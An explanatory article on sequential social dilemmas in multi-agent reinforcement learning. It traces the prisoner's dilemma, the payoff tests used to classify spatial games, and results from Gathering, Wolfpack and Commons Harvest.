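# Sequential social dilemmas and the multi-agent learning testbeds built from the prisoner's dilemma

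## The prisoner's dilemma and what its simplicity leaves out

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by defecting in some circumstances, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Fishing crews who share a stock of cod face one. The best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game with two players, two moves and a table of payoffs, which game theorists have studied since 1950. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, introduced sequential social dilemmas, a family of games that put the conflict of the prisoner's dilemma into a simulated world with space and time. Software agents in these games have to learn by trial and error how to cooperate or defect. A later test suite, Melting Pot, uses games of this kind to test how agents fare with partners they have never met. The newer games take most of their vocabulary from the prisoner's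 dilemma, and objections to that game led researchers to look for a richer model.

### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first studied the game at the Rand Corporation in early 1950. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession, to see whether people would reach what game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only its own move. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of Stanford psychologists. Many accounts also credit him with the name, but the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the name's first appearance in print to Luce and Raiffa in 1957.

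In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

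Without the story, this is a matrix game: each player makes one choice, and a table gives the payoffs. Staying silent becomes "cooperate" and confessing becomes "defect". The payoffs have traditional names: R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation that a lone defector collects, and S the "sucker" payoff of the player who cooperated with that defector. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the paper that introduced the newer games, use these numbers:

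| Payoff to you | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 4 | P = 1 |

Defecting pays 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection therefore dominates, and a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see it. The prisoner's dilemma is one of several games with a conflict of this sort, though, and Leibo and colleagues adopt a broader test. A matrix game is a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four inequalities:

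1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an equal chance of exploiting and being the victim.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The third inequality matters when the players meet more than once. If T were 7 instead of 4, two players who took turns exploiting each other would each collect 7 every two rounds, while steady cooperation would earn them only 6 each. It would then be odd to treat steady cooperation as the goal.

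Greed and fear are the two motives to defect: gaining from a cooperator, and avoiding exploitation by a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organizations, restricts both words to differences between payoffs and makes no claim about feelings. That is the sense in use here, and it suits software agents, in which nobody has to assume an emotion. Greed is T − R and fear is P − S. Leibo and colleagues' three standard games differ in which of the two is positive:

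| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each wants to hold course while the other swerves. A driver who is sure that the other will hold course does best to swerve, so there is greed but no fear. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or go after smaller game alone. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who shows up, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and the only reason to defect is doubt that the partner will show up. All three games pass the test for a social dilemma, so we cannot tell from the label alone how hard cooperation will be.

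### Playing more than once

Repetition makes cooperation possible because a player can base its move on what the other did before. The simplest such rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With the payoffs above, a player who defects against tit-for-tat gains 1 at once. If it then goes back to cooperating, it loses 3 in the next round, and if it keeps defecting, it loses 2 in every later round. If each round is followed by another with probability p, either course lowers the player's expected total payoff once p exceeds one third. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit-for-tat won. It won again in a second tournament, whose sixty-three entrants had all seen the results of the first. Enthusiasm for it has since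 cooled. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that tit-for-tat finished only fourteenth of fifty in a close replica of Axelrod's tournament in the mid-2000s. Tit-for-tat also does badly when players make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally make the wrong move by accident, they fall into long runs of retaliation, and over a long game their average payoff falls towards the mean of the four payoffs, which is 2 here, compared with 3 for error-free play. Nor does repetition make cooperation likely, because unconditional defection by both players remains an equilibrium of the repeated game.

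The players of a repeated matrix game remember, but their world stands still. Every round offers the same two moves and the same table.

### Learning agents and Markov games

The newer games drop that assumption, and they replace the rational player with one that learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. Nobody tells it which action was right. What it learns is a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and the aim is a high return, the total reward it collects over an episode. Often the return discounts the future. A reward that arrives t steps from now then counts for γ^t of its value, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so that

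return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, the default in the 2017 experiments, a reward a hundred steps away is discounted to about 37% of its value. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the return from each action in each situation. After every step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation.

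A Markov game puts several such agents in one world. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once all players have acted, and a reward function for each player. If the players are herders on a shared meadow, the state is the height of the grass and the position of every animal. The joint action is where all the herders drive their animals that morning, and the next state is a meadow with less grass in some places. Each herder's reward is the milk from their own cows. In most of the games discussed here, players see only part of the state. A matrix game is the special case with a single state that every player sees in full.

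An agent that learns alongside another learner faces a problem that a lone agent does not, as the Chicken table shows. Suppose two agents play repeatedly, each trying to learn which move gives a higher reward. At first both mostly cooperate. Each discovers that defecting against a cooperator gives 4 while cooperating gives 3, so each switches to defecting. Both now get 0, although cooperating with a defector would give 1, so each has a reason to switch back. Each agent's partner changed after the agent had learned how to respond to it. Du and colleagues describe this as non-stationarity: whenever one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for the others. The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes a lone agent in a world with fixed rules, so it does not guarantee that result here.

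Some methods try to model or influence the other learner. Leibo and colleagues instead left the instability in. They used independent learners, each of which learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. They regarded this as a form of bounded rationality that was reasonable for their purpose, which was to describe what happens when self-interested learners share a world, not to find the algorithm such learners ought to use.

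### Eight limits of the table

Leibo and colleagues list five features of real social dilemmas that matrix games ignore, and these are the first five below. The other three come from political economy and game theory.

1. Real dilemmas extend over time. A herder does not decide once, on a given morning, whether to ruin the meadow. The damage builds up over a season of small choices.
2. Cooperation and defection belong to policies and not to single acts. Leading one cow to the meadow on a Tuesday is neither; it takes the pattern of the whole season to tell. In the table, "cooperate" is a button.
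3. Cooperation comes in degrees. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, sets out a version of the herders' problem in which the meadow can feed L animals. To cooperate is to graze L/2, and to defect is to graze as many as one can sell at a profit. The payoffs (R = 10, S = −1, T = 11, P = 0) make it a proper prisoner's dilemma, but a herder who grazes just one animal too many has no row in the table.
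4. Choices are only roughly simultaneous. One player can often see what the other is starting to do and respond to it.
5. Information is partial. Players decide without knowing the full state of the world or what everyone else is up to. Limits 4 and 5 can pull against each other: people who pollute a lake do not act all at once, but they may learn what their neighbours did only from the state of the water, after making their own choice.
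6. The game has two players. More players can change the logic as well as the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of twenty-five supporters of a proposal who must decide whether to bother voting, when thirteen votes will carry it. If exactly twelve others vote, the last supporter does better by voting too, so defection no longer dominates. There are now equilibria in which just enough people cooperate, but it is hard to see how a large group would find one of them.
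7. The modeller fixes the payoffs. The prisoners cannot change the prosecutor's terms. Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on shared resources, considered it dangerous to build policy on this metaphor, because many people who share a resource can change the rules. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey did. After more than a decade of trial and error they had a system in which they draw lots for named fishing sites each September and then move along by one site every day. Anyone who cheats runs into the person whose turn it is.
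8. Nobody can talk, choose a partner or leave. Ostrom's herders defect because each chooses independently, with no means of making a binding contract. An exit alone makes a difference. Give both players the option of staying out, for a payoff somewhere between P and R, and mutual defection stops being an equilibrium, since either player would rather stay out than be half of a pair of defectors. In experiments by Orbell and Dawes (1993), participants who could stay out earned more on average than those who had to play.

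These are limits of the two-by-two table rather than of game theory as a whole, since game theorists had studied many-player, optional and staggered versions of the dilemma long before 2017. Leibo and colleagues also concede that if the richer game led to the same conclusions as the table, Occam's razor would favour the table. Their case for the richer game is that an agent in a world with space and time must learn how to cooperate or defect while it is still learning which of the two brings more reward. They add that one may be far harder to learn than the other, a difference that no choice of the payoffs R, S, T and P can express.

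### From 2017 to 2026

Leibo and colleagues presented the first two games at a conference in May 2017 and defined a sequential social dilemma, roughly, as a Markov game whose cooperative and defecting policies earn returns that satisfy the four inequalities. Attempts to make agents cooperate began almost at once, and *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) gives dates for the main early steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich adapted tit-for-tat to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. In 2018 Foerster and others published LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for its opponent's next learning step, and Hughes and others built an aversion to inequality into the agents' rewards. In 2019 Jaques and others rewarded agents for influencing other agents. The two Melting Pot papers, of 2021 and 2022, then turned to partners that an agent had not met in training.

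The 2017 definition, which covered two players who stood to gain and lose the same amounts, is still in use, with alterations. In February, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) restated the inequalities separately for each player, so that they apply when one has more at stake than the other. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), from April, defines the games for any number of players. In May, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) applied automated research to these games, with the caveat that the resulting cooperation came from optimising all the agents jointly and was not an equilibrium among self-interested ones. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), from July, sorts the games into public goods, where individuals give something up to provide a benefit for everyone, and commons,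 where they must limit what they take from a shared stock. The latest paper, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), from October, returns to reciprocity between learners, the idea behind tit-for-tat.

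## How a spatial game is shown to be a social dilemma

Researchers can check a payoff table directly against the four inequalities, but a game on a grid has no such table. Its rules fix how fast apples grow back and what an apple is worth. Whether those rules create a social dilemma depends on what agents can earn by playing in different ways. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) acknowledges that building the incentives of a social dilemma out of the rules of such a world is not straightforward. Researchers therefore obtain agents that cooperate and agents that defect, let them play each other, and test the returns against the inequalities.

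### From policies to a payoff table

Leibo and colleagues turned this procedure into a definition, which we can follow in four steps.

1. Take a Markov game with two players and pick a starting state.
2. Pick a measure of behaviour and two thresholds on it. Policies that score below the lower threshold form the cooperative set, and policies that score above the upper one form the defecting set, so no policy is in both. In Gathering, where two players collect apples and can knock each other out of play for a while with a beam, the measure is aggressiveness: how often a player fires, relative to the time that both are in play.
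3. Put long-term returns where the table had payoffs. Let V(a, b) be the discounted return that a player can expect from following policy a while the partner follows policy b. For a cooperative policy c and a defecting policy d, R = V(c, c), S = V(c, d), T = V(d, c) and P = V(d, d).
4. Check the four inequalities. If the returns satisfy them for at least one starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

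Leibo and colleagues formally define a sequential social dilemma as a game together with a cooperative set and a defecting set, so a map and its rules do not qualify on their own.

Nobody can work out V from the rules of a game this complicated, so researchers estimated it by having trained policies play each other. They drew one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player, matched them for an episode of 1,000 steps, and entered the rewards in the cell for that pairing. They repeated this until the averages settled. The resulting table is called an empirical payoff matrix.

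Take an invented game. Two pickers share an orchard, and either can lock the other out for a while. An analyst counts how often each picker goes for the lock. A policy that does so fewer than 2 times in 100 steps counts as cooperative, and one that does so more than 8 times counts as defecting. The average returns, in apples, are these:

| Your return | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
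| You cooperate | R = 30 | S = 12 |
| You defect | T = 36 | P = 18 |

Mutual cooperation returns more than mutual defection (30 to 18) and more than cooperating with a defector (30 to 12), and twice R is more than T and S together (60 to 48). Greed, T − R, and fear, P − S, are both 6, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the analyst had taken the defectors from an earlier stage of training, when they still wasted time fumbling with the lock and collected 27 apples against a cooperator instead of 36. If, for simplicity, the other three returns stay the same, greed drops to −3 while fear is still 6. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, although the orchard is the same.

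In the 2017 experiments, the game settings also changed the payoff matrix. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back in Gathering and how long a player stayed out after a hit. Most of the Gathering settings that passed the test gave a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their other game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt one prey, gave Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt at different settings. Some settings failed the test, either because mutual cooperation did not beat mutual defection or because there was neither greed nor fear. Calling Gathering a social dilemma without specifying the settings is therefore a little imprecise. In the 2025 study of reputation, human participants and simulated agents played with different settings, so the researchers ran the test on both versions.

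*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) calculates payoff matrices for a Stag Hunt played on a five-by-five grid. Two agents who reach the stag together get 25 each, an agent who reaches it alone gets −1, and a plant is worth 2. In three of the eight versions, independent learners ended up gathering plants almost every time, so the researchers had defectors but no cooperators with which to fill in the matrix. They produced cooperators by first training agents in a world where plants were worth nothing and every step lost them half a point, then moving them to the original game. In one of the three versions, the first player's returns were R = 15.29, S = 0.49, T = 2.02 and P = 1.98, which is clearly a Stag Hunt. In the other two, R was 10.76 and 8.38, while S, T and P hardly changed. A joint hunt is worth 25 to each agent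 in all three versions, so R here reflects how often the trained cooperators caught the stag together.

### More than two players

A table for five players with two policies each has 32 cells. But if the players are interchangeable, a player's return depends only on its own policy and how many of the others cooperate. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots this return against the number of other players who cooperate, with one curve for a player who cooperates and another for a player who defects.

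Here is an invented case. Five players live by a river. Each player who cleans it pays 5 and adds 2 to everyone's return, including their own. If x others clean, a player who cleans as well gets 2(x + 1) − 5, and a player who does not gets 2x:

| Others who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return if you clean | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Return if you do not | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

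The curves are parallel lines three points apart, so a player always gets 3 more by not cleaning. In equilibrium nobody cleans and everyone gets 0, although everyone would get 5 if all five cleaned.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, made the diagram the basis of a definition for any number of players. It has three conditions:

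- Players do better if all cooperate than if all defect (here, 5 against 0).
- A cooperator does better if all cooperate than if everyone else defects (5 against −3).
- There is fear, greed or both. Fear means that defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it pays more when most others do. The cleaning game has both.

The last condition should depend on how much one player would gain by switching from cooperating to defecting, which the diagram's two curves show. The formulas that Hughes and colleagues print for it instead compare a defector with a cooperator in the same group. By that comparison, a free-rider nearly always looks better off, because only the cleaners give up points to clean. If each cleaner added 6 to everyone's return instead of 2, cleaning would leave the cleaner 1 point better off and nobody would have a reason to stop, yet free-riders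 would still earn 5 more than the cleaners in their group. Hughes and colleagues use the gain from switching when they interpret their own two-player examples. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *OpenSocialJax*, a new benchmark for language models, although they reprint the formulas unchanged.

The definition also has no counterpart to the inequality 2R > T + S, which ensures that two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector. Suppose that three cleaners are enough in the river example, so that a fourth and a fifth each give up 5 and add nothing. If all five clean, each gets 6 − 5 = 1, which still beats the 0 of universal defection. A lone cleaner still gets −3, and a player who leaves the work to the four others gets 6. The game therefore meets all three conditions. But universal cooperation is a poor target, because the group earns 15 in total with three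 cleaners and only 5 with five.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues had already drawn such diagrams from trained agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). In their game, apples grow back faster when more apples hang nearby, and a player can tag another with a beam, which removes that player for 25 steps. Each player on the diagram chose between a policy that tags and one that does not. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers however many of each there were, so everyone tags in equilibrium. The group's average return, however, was highest with seven non-taggers. The diagram changed during training because the agents' play improved, while the rules stayed the same. After 500 episodes, each player who switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of all the others. By 3,000 episodes, once more than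 five players had given up tagging, a further switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers.

All of this assumes that players are interchangeable. When some players earn more from an apple than others, one pair of curves is not enough, so *Fairness over Equality* plots returns separately for each type of player.

### How much sharing would end the dilemma

A diagram shows that there is a temptation to defect, but it is an awkward way to compare one game with another. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, boil the comparison down to one number. Suppose that n players agree in advance to keep a share s of their own rewards and to split the rest equally among the others. Each player then receives

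s × (own return) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' returns).

When s = 1, players keep their original rewards. When s = 1/n, each player gets the group's average reward, so whatever is good for the group is good for each member. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every player prefers to cooperate. The lower it is, the more of their rewards players have to give away before they all prefer to cooperate.

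In the river game with no limit on useful cleaners, a player who decides to clean loses 3 and adds 2 to the return of each of the four others. After sharing, the change in the cleaner's own return is

−3s + (1 − s)/4 × 8 = 2 − 5s,

which is positive as long as s is below 0.4. At exactly 0.4 the player is indifferent, and Willis and colleagues require a strict preference, so 0.4 is a ceiling that s has to stay under. The result agrees with an example of their own, in which players pay into a fund that multiplies the money by k and divides it among all n of them. Full cooperation there needs s below k/n. Our cleaner turns 5 into 10 for the group, so k is 2, and 2/5 is 0.4.

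This algebra can't be done for a learned game, so Willis and colleagues measured the level by training agents in three games from Melting Pot. They started with one agent and added others one at a time until the map was full, which produced agents with selfish habits. Then they lowered s step by step and looked for the highest value at which the group earned about as much as at the best value they tried.

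| Game | Players | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | between 0.29 and 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | between 0.25 and 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none: not a social dilemma |

In Commons Harvest, apples never grow back in a patch that players have picked bare. The group collected an average of 295 apples at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. At s = 0.29, an agent values its own apple two and a half times as much as anyone else's, so the agents cooperated without valuing all apples equally. In Clean Up, apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and the best result came at s = 0.25.

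I would not read much into the difference between Clean Up and Commons Harvest. There were five training runs for each value of s, and the test that ruled out 0.29 for Clean Up gave p = 0.06. Willis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, but with the more common 0.05, Clean Up would fall in the same range as Commons Harvest. "Full cooperation" here also means the best that these agents managed to learn, because even at their best, the seven agents in Commons Harvest together collected fewer apples than a single agent did alone on the map.

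Externality Mushrooms does not meet the definition of a social dilemma used by Willis and colleagues. Their definition is stricter than that of Hughes and colleagues and requires every switch from defecting to cooperating to raise the group's total, but in this game the total was highest with one defector. A red mushroom gives 1 to whoever eats it, a green one gives 2 shared among all the players, and a blue one gives 3 shared among everyone except the eater. These rewards seem to set private benefit against public benefit, but each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow, and in the long run even a purely selfish agent does best in a group that eats green. Agents trained from scratch with all five players on the map nevertheless ate red mushrooms almost exclusively, because the benefits of green ones arrive too many steps later for them to learn from. An observer who saw only those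 agents could mistake this failure to learn their own interest for greed.

### Whose idea of defection?

So the test can show that a designer's intuition was wrong, which is a point in its favour. But it also leaves a lot to the analyst, including how to produce the cooperators and defectors, and studies of Clean Up have done this in different ways. Hughes and colleagues removed the defectors' ability to clean and gave the other agents a small reward for the group's success. For defectors, Willis and colleagues used agents trained only on their own rewards. These agents do clean, but they tend to let the river get dirtier than the cooperators would before they start. *SocialJax* (2025), another suite of such games, gets its cooperators by training agents on a common reward. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna, a language model from OpenAI, play all five agents in a modified Clean Up. They changed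 only one item in its instructions, which told cooperators to care about the whole group and defectors to care only about their own score. Defectors could still clean.

In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues found greed but no fear when defectors were selfish players who could still clean when it suited them. A lone cooperator among these defectors earned more than a defector did when everyone defected, since apples grow only if somebody cleans. In their version of the harvest game, defectors earned more than cooperators whatever the others did, so both motives were present. Each point on these diagrams is based on three runs. The Clean Up finding is plausible, but we cannot apply it to defectors who are unable to clean.

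The formal definition classifies policies as cooperative or defecting by thresholds on a behaviour measure. For the Gathering matrices, however, Leibo and colleagues classified them by training conditions. The cooperators were trained where apples were plentiful and a hit removed a player briefly, and the defectors where apples were scarce and removals were long. The two groups then played each other at every setting tested. A matrix for a setting with plentiful apples therefore includes defectors trained under scarcity, although agents trained in that setting might never have learned to play that way. The matrix describes a hypothetical choice in which each player must adopt one of two fixed policies for the whole episode.

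That choice excludes many policies. In the invented orchard, a picker who goes for the lock 5 times in 100 steps is neither a cooperator nor a defector. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and attribute it to cooperation being a matter of degree. A policy that goes for the lock only after the other picker has done so is harder to classify. It scores zero against a peaceful partner and may score above 8 against an aggressive one, so its label depends on which partner it was measured with. This policy is roughly tit-for-tat, so a table with one row for cooperation and one for defection leaves out the kind of policy that made cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

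*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) tests for a social dilemma without labelling policies. It uses the price of anarchy, which divides the highest total return the players could reach together by the total at their worst Nash equilibrium. If the ratio is above 1, the game counts as a social dilemma. If each of the five players by the river starts with 10 points, the worst equilibrium totals 50 and universal cleaning totals 75, so the ratio is 1.5. This test requires finding the worst equilibrium among all possible policies, and Yasir and colleagues note that even verifying an equilibrium is often intractable in games of this sort. Labelled policies are crude, but they make it feasible to test whether a game is a social dilemma.

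### Back to the table

An obvious objection to this procedure is that it reduces spatial games to the kind of table they were supposed to replace, in which cooperating is a single action. Researchers compress an episode of 1,000 steps into one choice between cooperating and defecting, then check the resulting payoffs against the inequalities that define a social dilemma in matrix games. If this table settles whether there is a dilemma, it is unclear what the spatial game adds.

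Leibo and colleagues argue that the payoff table shows only whether a game is a social dilemma. Very different games can map to the same matrix game. Gathering and Wolfpack both yield prisoner's dilemmas, yet agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, a difference the tables would not predict. The researchers' explanation is that defection is the harder skill in Gathering, where it means hitting a moving rival, while cooperation is the harder skill in Wolfpack, where it means hunting as a pair.

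I find this persuasive up to a point, but the evidence comes from games with the same type of matrix. Two prisoner's dilemmas can differ considerably in how strong greed and fear are, and the comparison of network sizes ran across a range of settings. A cleaner experiment would hold the four returns fixed and vary only how hard the game is to play. Yasir and colleagues claim something close to this, reporting that versions of their Stag Hunt can map to the same matrix game and still lead agents to very different strategies. However, they computed matrices only for the three versions in which agents settled on plants, and not for the five in which agents learned to hunt, so the matrices of the two groups can't be compared.

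Their results support Leibo and colleagues in another way. With returns of 15.29, 0.49, 2.02 and 1.98, hunting has the higher expected return if the partner hunts with a probability above about 10%. For the other two versions, the threshold is below 20%. Yasir and colleagues describe gathering plants as the equilibrium that minimises risk, but with thresholds this low, a player who knew the returns would hunt. The agents did not, even after the researchers searched for better training settings and trained them for twelve times as long, so something not captured in the table of returns kept them from hunting.

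Fear of the other player may not have been the cause, either. As a baseline, Yasir and colleagues trained a single policy that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward. A single controller faces no dilemma because no other player can exploit it, yet its results in those three versions resembled those of the independent learners. A randomly moving stag is hard to catch, and agents that have not learned to catch it look like agents that have chosen to defect.

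## What self-interested learners do in the founding games

Gathering, Wolfpack, Commons Harvest and Clean Up date from 2017 and 2018, and researchers still use them or close variants. The first experiment in each game put independent learners on the map and rewarded each one only for what it got itself. The agents' behavior depended partly on which actions were rewarded, as it would in a payoff table, and partly on what they managed to learn.

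### Gathering

Two players share a map with a patch of apples. An apple is worth 1 point to whoever collects it and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Either player can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hits don't change either player's score, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

Leibo and colleagues gave each player its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each action given what the player can see. A player saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and chose among eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing and standing still. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Players' actions were all random at first, and the random share fell to 10% over training. Each player learned from a store of its recent experience,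 so it gradually forgot how the other player used to behave. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so the 40 million training steps in Gathering amount to 40,000 episodes.

The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out, then measured how often the trained players fired. Players fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it nearly always rose.

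A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose a player can pick at most one apple every 2 steps, and the patch produces one every 5. Two peaceful players get 0.1 apples per step each. A player that spends 10 steps lining up its shots gives up 1 apple. If the rival is then out for 25 steps, the shooter collects 0.2 apples per step instead of 0.1 and gains 2.5 apples. If the rival is out for only 5 steps, the shooter gains 0.5 apples, which is less than it gave up. If the patch produces an apple every step, both players are already picking as fast as they can, so removing the rival brings no gain.

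Leibo and colleagues call the removal time "conflict cost", which is a slightly confusing name, because the victim loses the time and that loss is what makes firing worthwhile for the shooter. Removal also explains the fear in Gathering's payoff matrix. A peaceful player with an aggressive partner never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players each get some because they keep knocking each other out.

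### Wolfpack

Here two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. In the game's story, scavengers may take the carcass from a lone wolf, but two wolves can guard it. Cooperating means hunting together and defecting means hunting alone.

Leibo and colleagues varied the radius and the team bonus, and counted the wolves present at each capture. Increasing either one raised the count. The wolves also found two ways to cooperate, which a payoff table would combine into a single row. In some runs they met first and then hunted together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

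The effect of the radius is harder to interpret than the effect of the bonus. With a larger radius, two wolves that ignored each other would more often both be inside it by chance when one of them made a catch, which may explain some of the rise in the count. Raising the bonus has no such side effect, so it gives better evidence that the wolves learned to hunt together because doing so earned them more reward.

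### The same change with opposite effects

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the rules fixed and changed the agents, starting with how much weight they gave to future rewards. In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. For Gathering, they suggest that the shooter benefits from a hit only over the following steps, by picking apples undisturbed. An apple 30 steps away counts for 74% of its value when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but for only 4% when γ is 0.9. They offer no explanation for Wolfpack.

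This is nearly the reverse of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against a tit-for-tat player, a defector gains now but earns less later, so a player that cares about the future has reason to cooperate. In Gathering, the aggressor has to wait for the benefit.

Agents in both games defected less when they stored a million steps of experience instead of 100,000. Leibo and colleagues explain that in Gathering, the extra experience with the other player helped agents more with dodging than with aiming, and in Wolfpack, it gave the wolves more chance to learn to coordinate.

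Leibo and colleagues compared two sizes of neural network and found that the larger one led to more defection in Gathering but less in Wolfpack.

Their explanation is that defection is the harder skill in Gathering and cooperation is the harder skill in Wolfpack, because each requires a player to keep track of the other. A peaceful player in Gathering needs to find apples and can almost ignore the other player. An aggressive one has to track a moving rival, turn to face it and hit it twice. An agent that cannot learn to do this gains nothing from firing and goes back to picking apples. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter needs to watch only the prey, while a cooperator must also keep track of its partner and time the catch. More capacity therefore helps agents learn to defect in Gathering and to cooperate in Wolfpack.

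A single payoff table cannot reproduce this effect of network size. In a matrix game, a player chooses between two actions, which even a tiny network can do. A larger network makes no difference because the game involves no aiming or joint hunting to get better at. Changing the payoffs does not help either, since raising T makes defection more tempting for agents with small and large networks alike. A modeller would need one table for small networks and another for large ones, and the change from the first to the second would have to favour defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

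Someone could fill in such tables afterwards by having trained agents of each size play. But the results would reflect what the agents had learned, much as the returns in the invented orchard changed once the defectors had learned to work the lock. Nobody could have predicted those numbers from the original table.

The argument is stronger than the evidence for it, which comes from two games, two network sizes and one learning rule. The networks were also tiny by later standards. Leibo and colleagues inferred the explanation from the pattern of results and did not report how often agents with the smaller network missed their shots, which would have tested it directly.

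Another possible explanation is that a larger network simply brings an agent closer to the best response to its partner. At some settings Wolfpack is a Stag Hunt, where the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate, but the Gathering dilemmas were mostly prisoner's dilemmas, where the best response is to defect. Better learners would then cooperate more in Wolfpack and less in Gathering, even if all four skills were equally hard to learn. An experiment with matched payoffs would distinguish the two explanations, but later researchers do not seem to have repeated even the original comparison. Perolat and colleagues did mix agents with one layer of 5 units and agents with two layers of 32 in Commons Harvest, but they plotted what each kind earned rather than how network size affected behavior.

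### Commons Harvest

Perolat and colleagues published Commons Harvest later in 2017. It is a game about a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone can harvest and that overuse destroys. An apple is again worth 1, but now apples grow back only near other apples. Hughes and colleagues used a variant in 2018, with different growth rates. The table gives the chance per step that an apple appears at an empty spot:

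| Apples within two squares | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In the 2017 version, an empty spot with five apples around it regrows an apple after 10 steps on average. With one apple nearby it takes 100 steps, and with none the spot stays empty until the next episode. A careful harvester therefore picks from the dense part of a cluster and leaves the last few apples. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains a reward of 1, but the patch then grows no more apples for anyone until the next episode.

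An agent alone on the map learned to leave apples to regrow, since no other agent could take them, and its route ended up close to the best possible. The main experiments used twelve independent learners with deep Q-networks like those in Gathering. These agents could also fire a beam, and in this game a single hit was enough to remove an agent for 25 steps.

The reward of any one agent is a poor guide to what a group like this is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures. With N agents, T steps and Rᵢ for the return of agent i, they are:

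- Efficiency, the total reward per step: U = ΣRᵢ / T.
- Equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: E = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣRᵢ).
- Sustainability, the average time step at which agents collect their rewards.
- Peace, the average number of agents in play: P = (NT − all steps that agents spend in time-out) / T.

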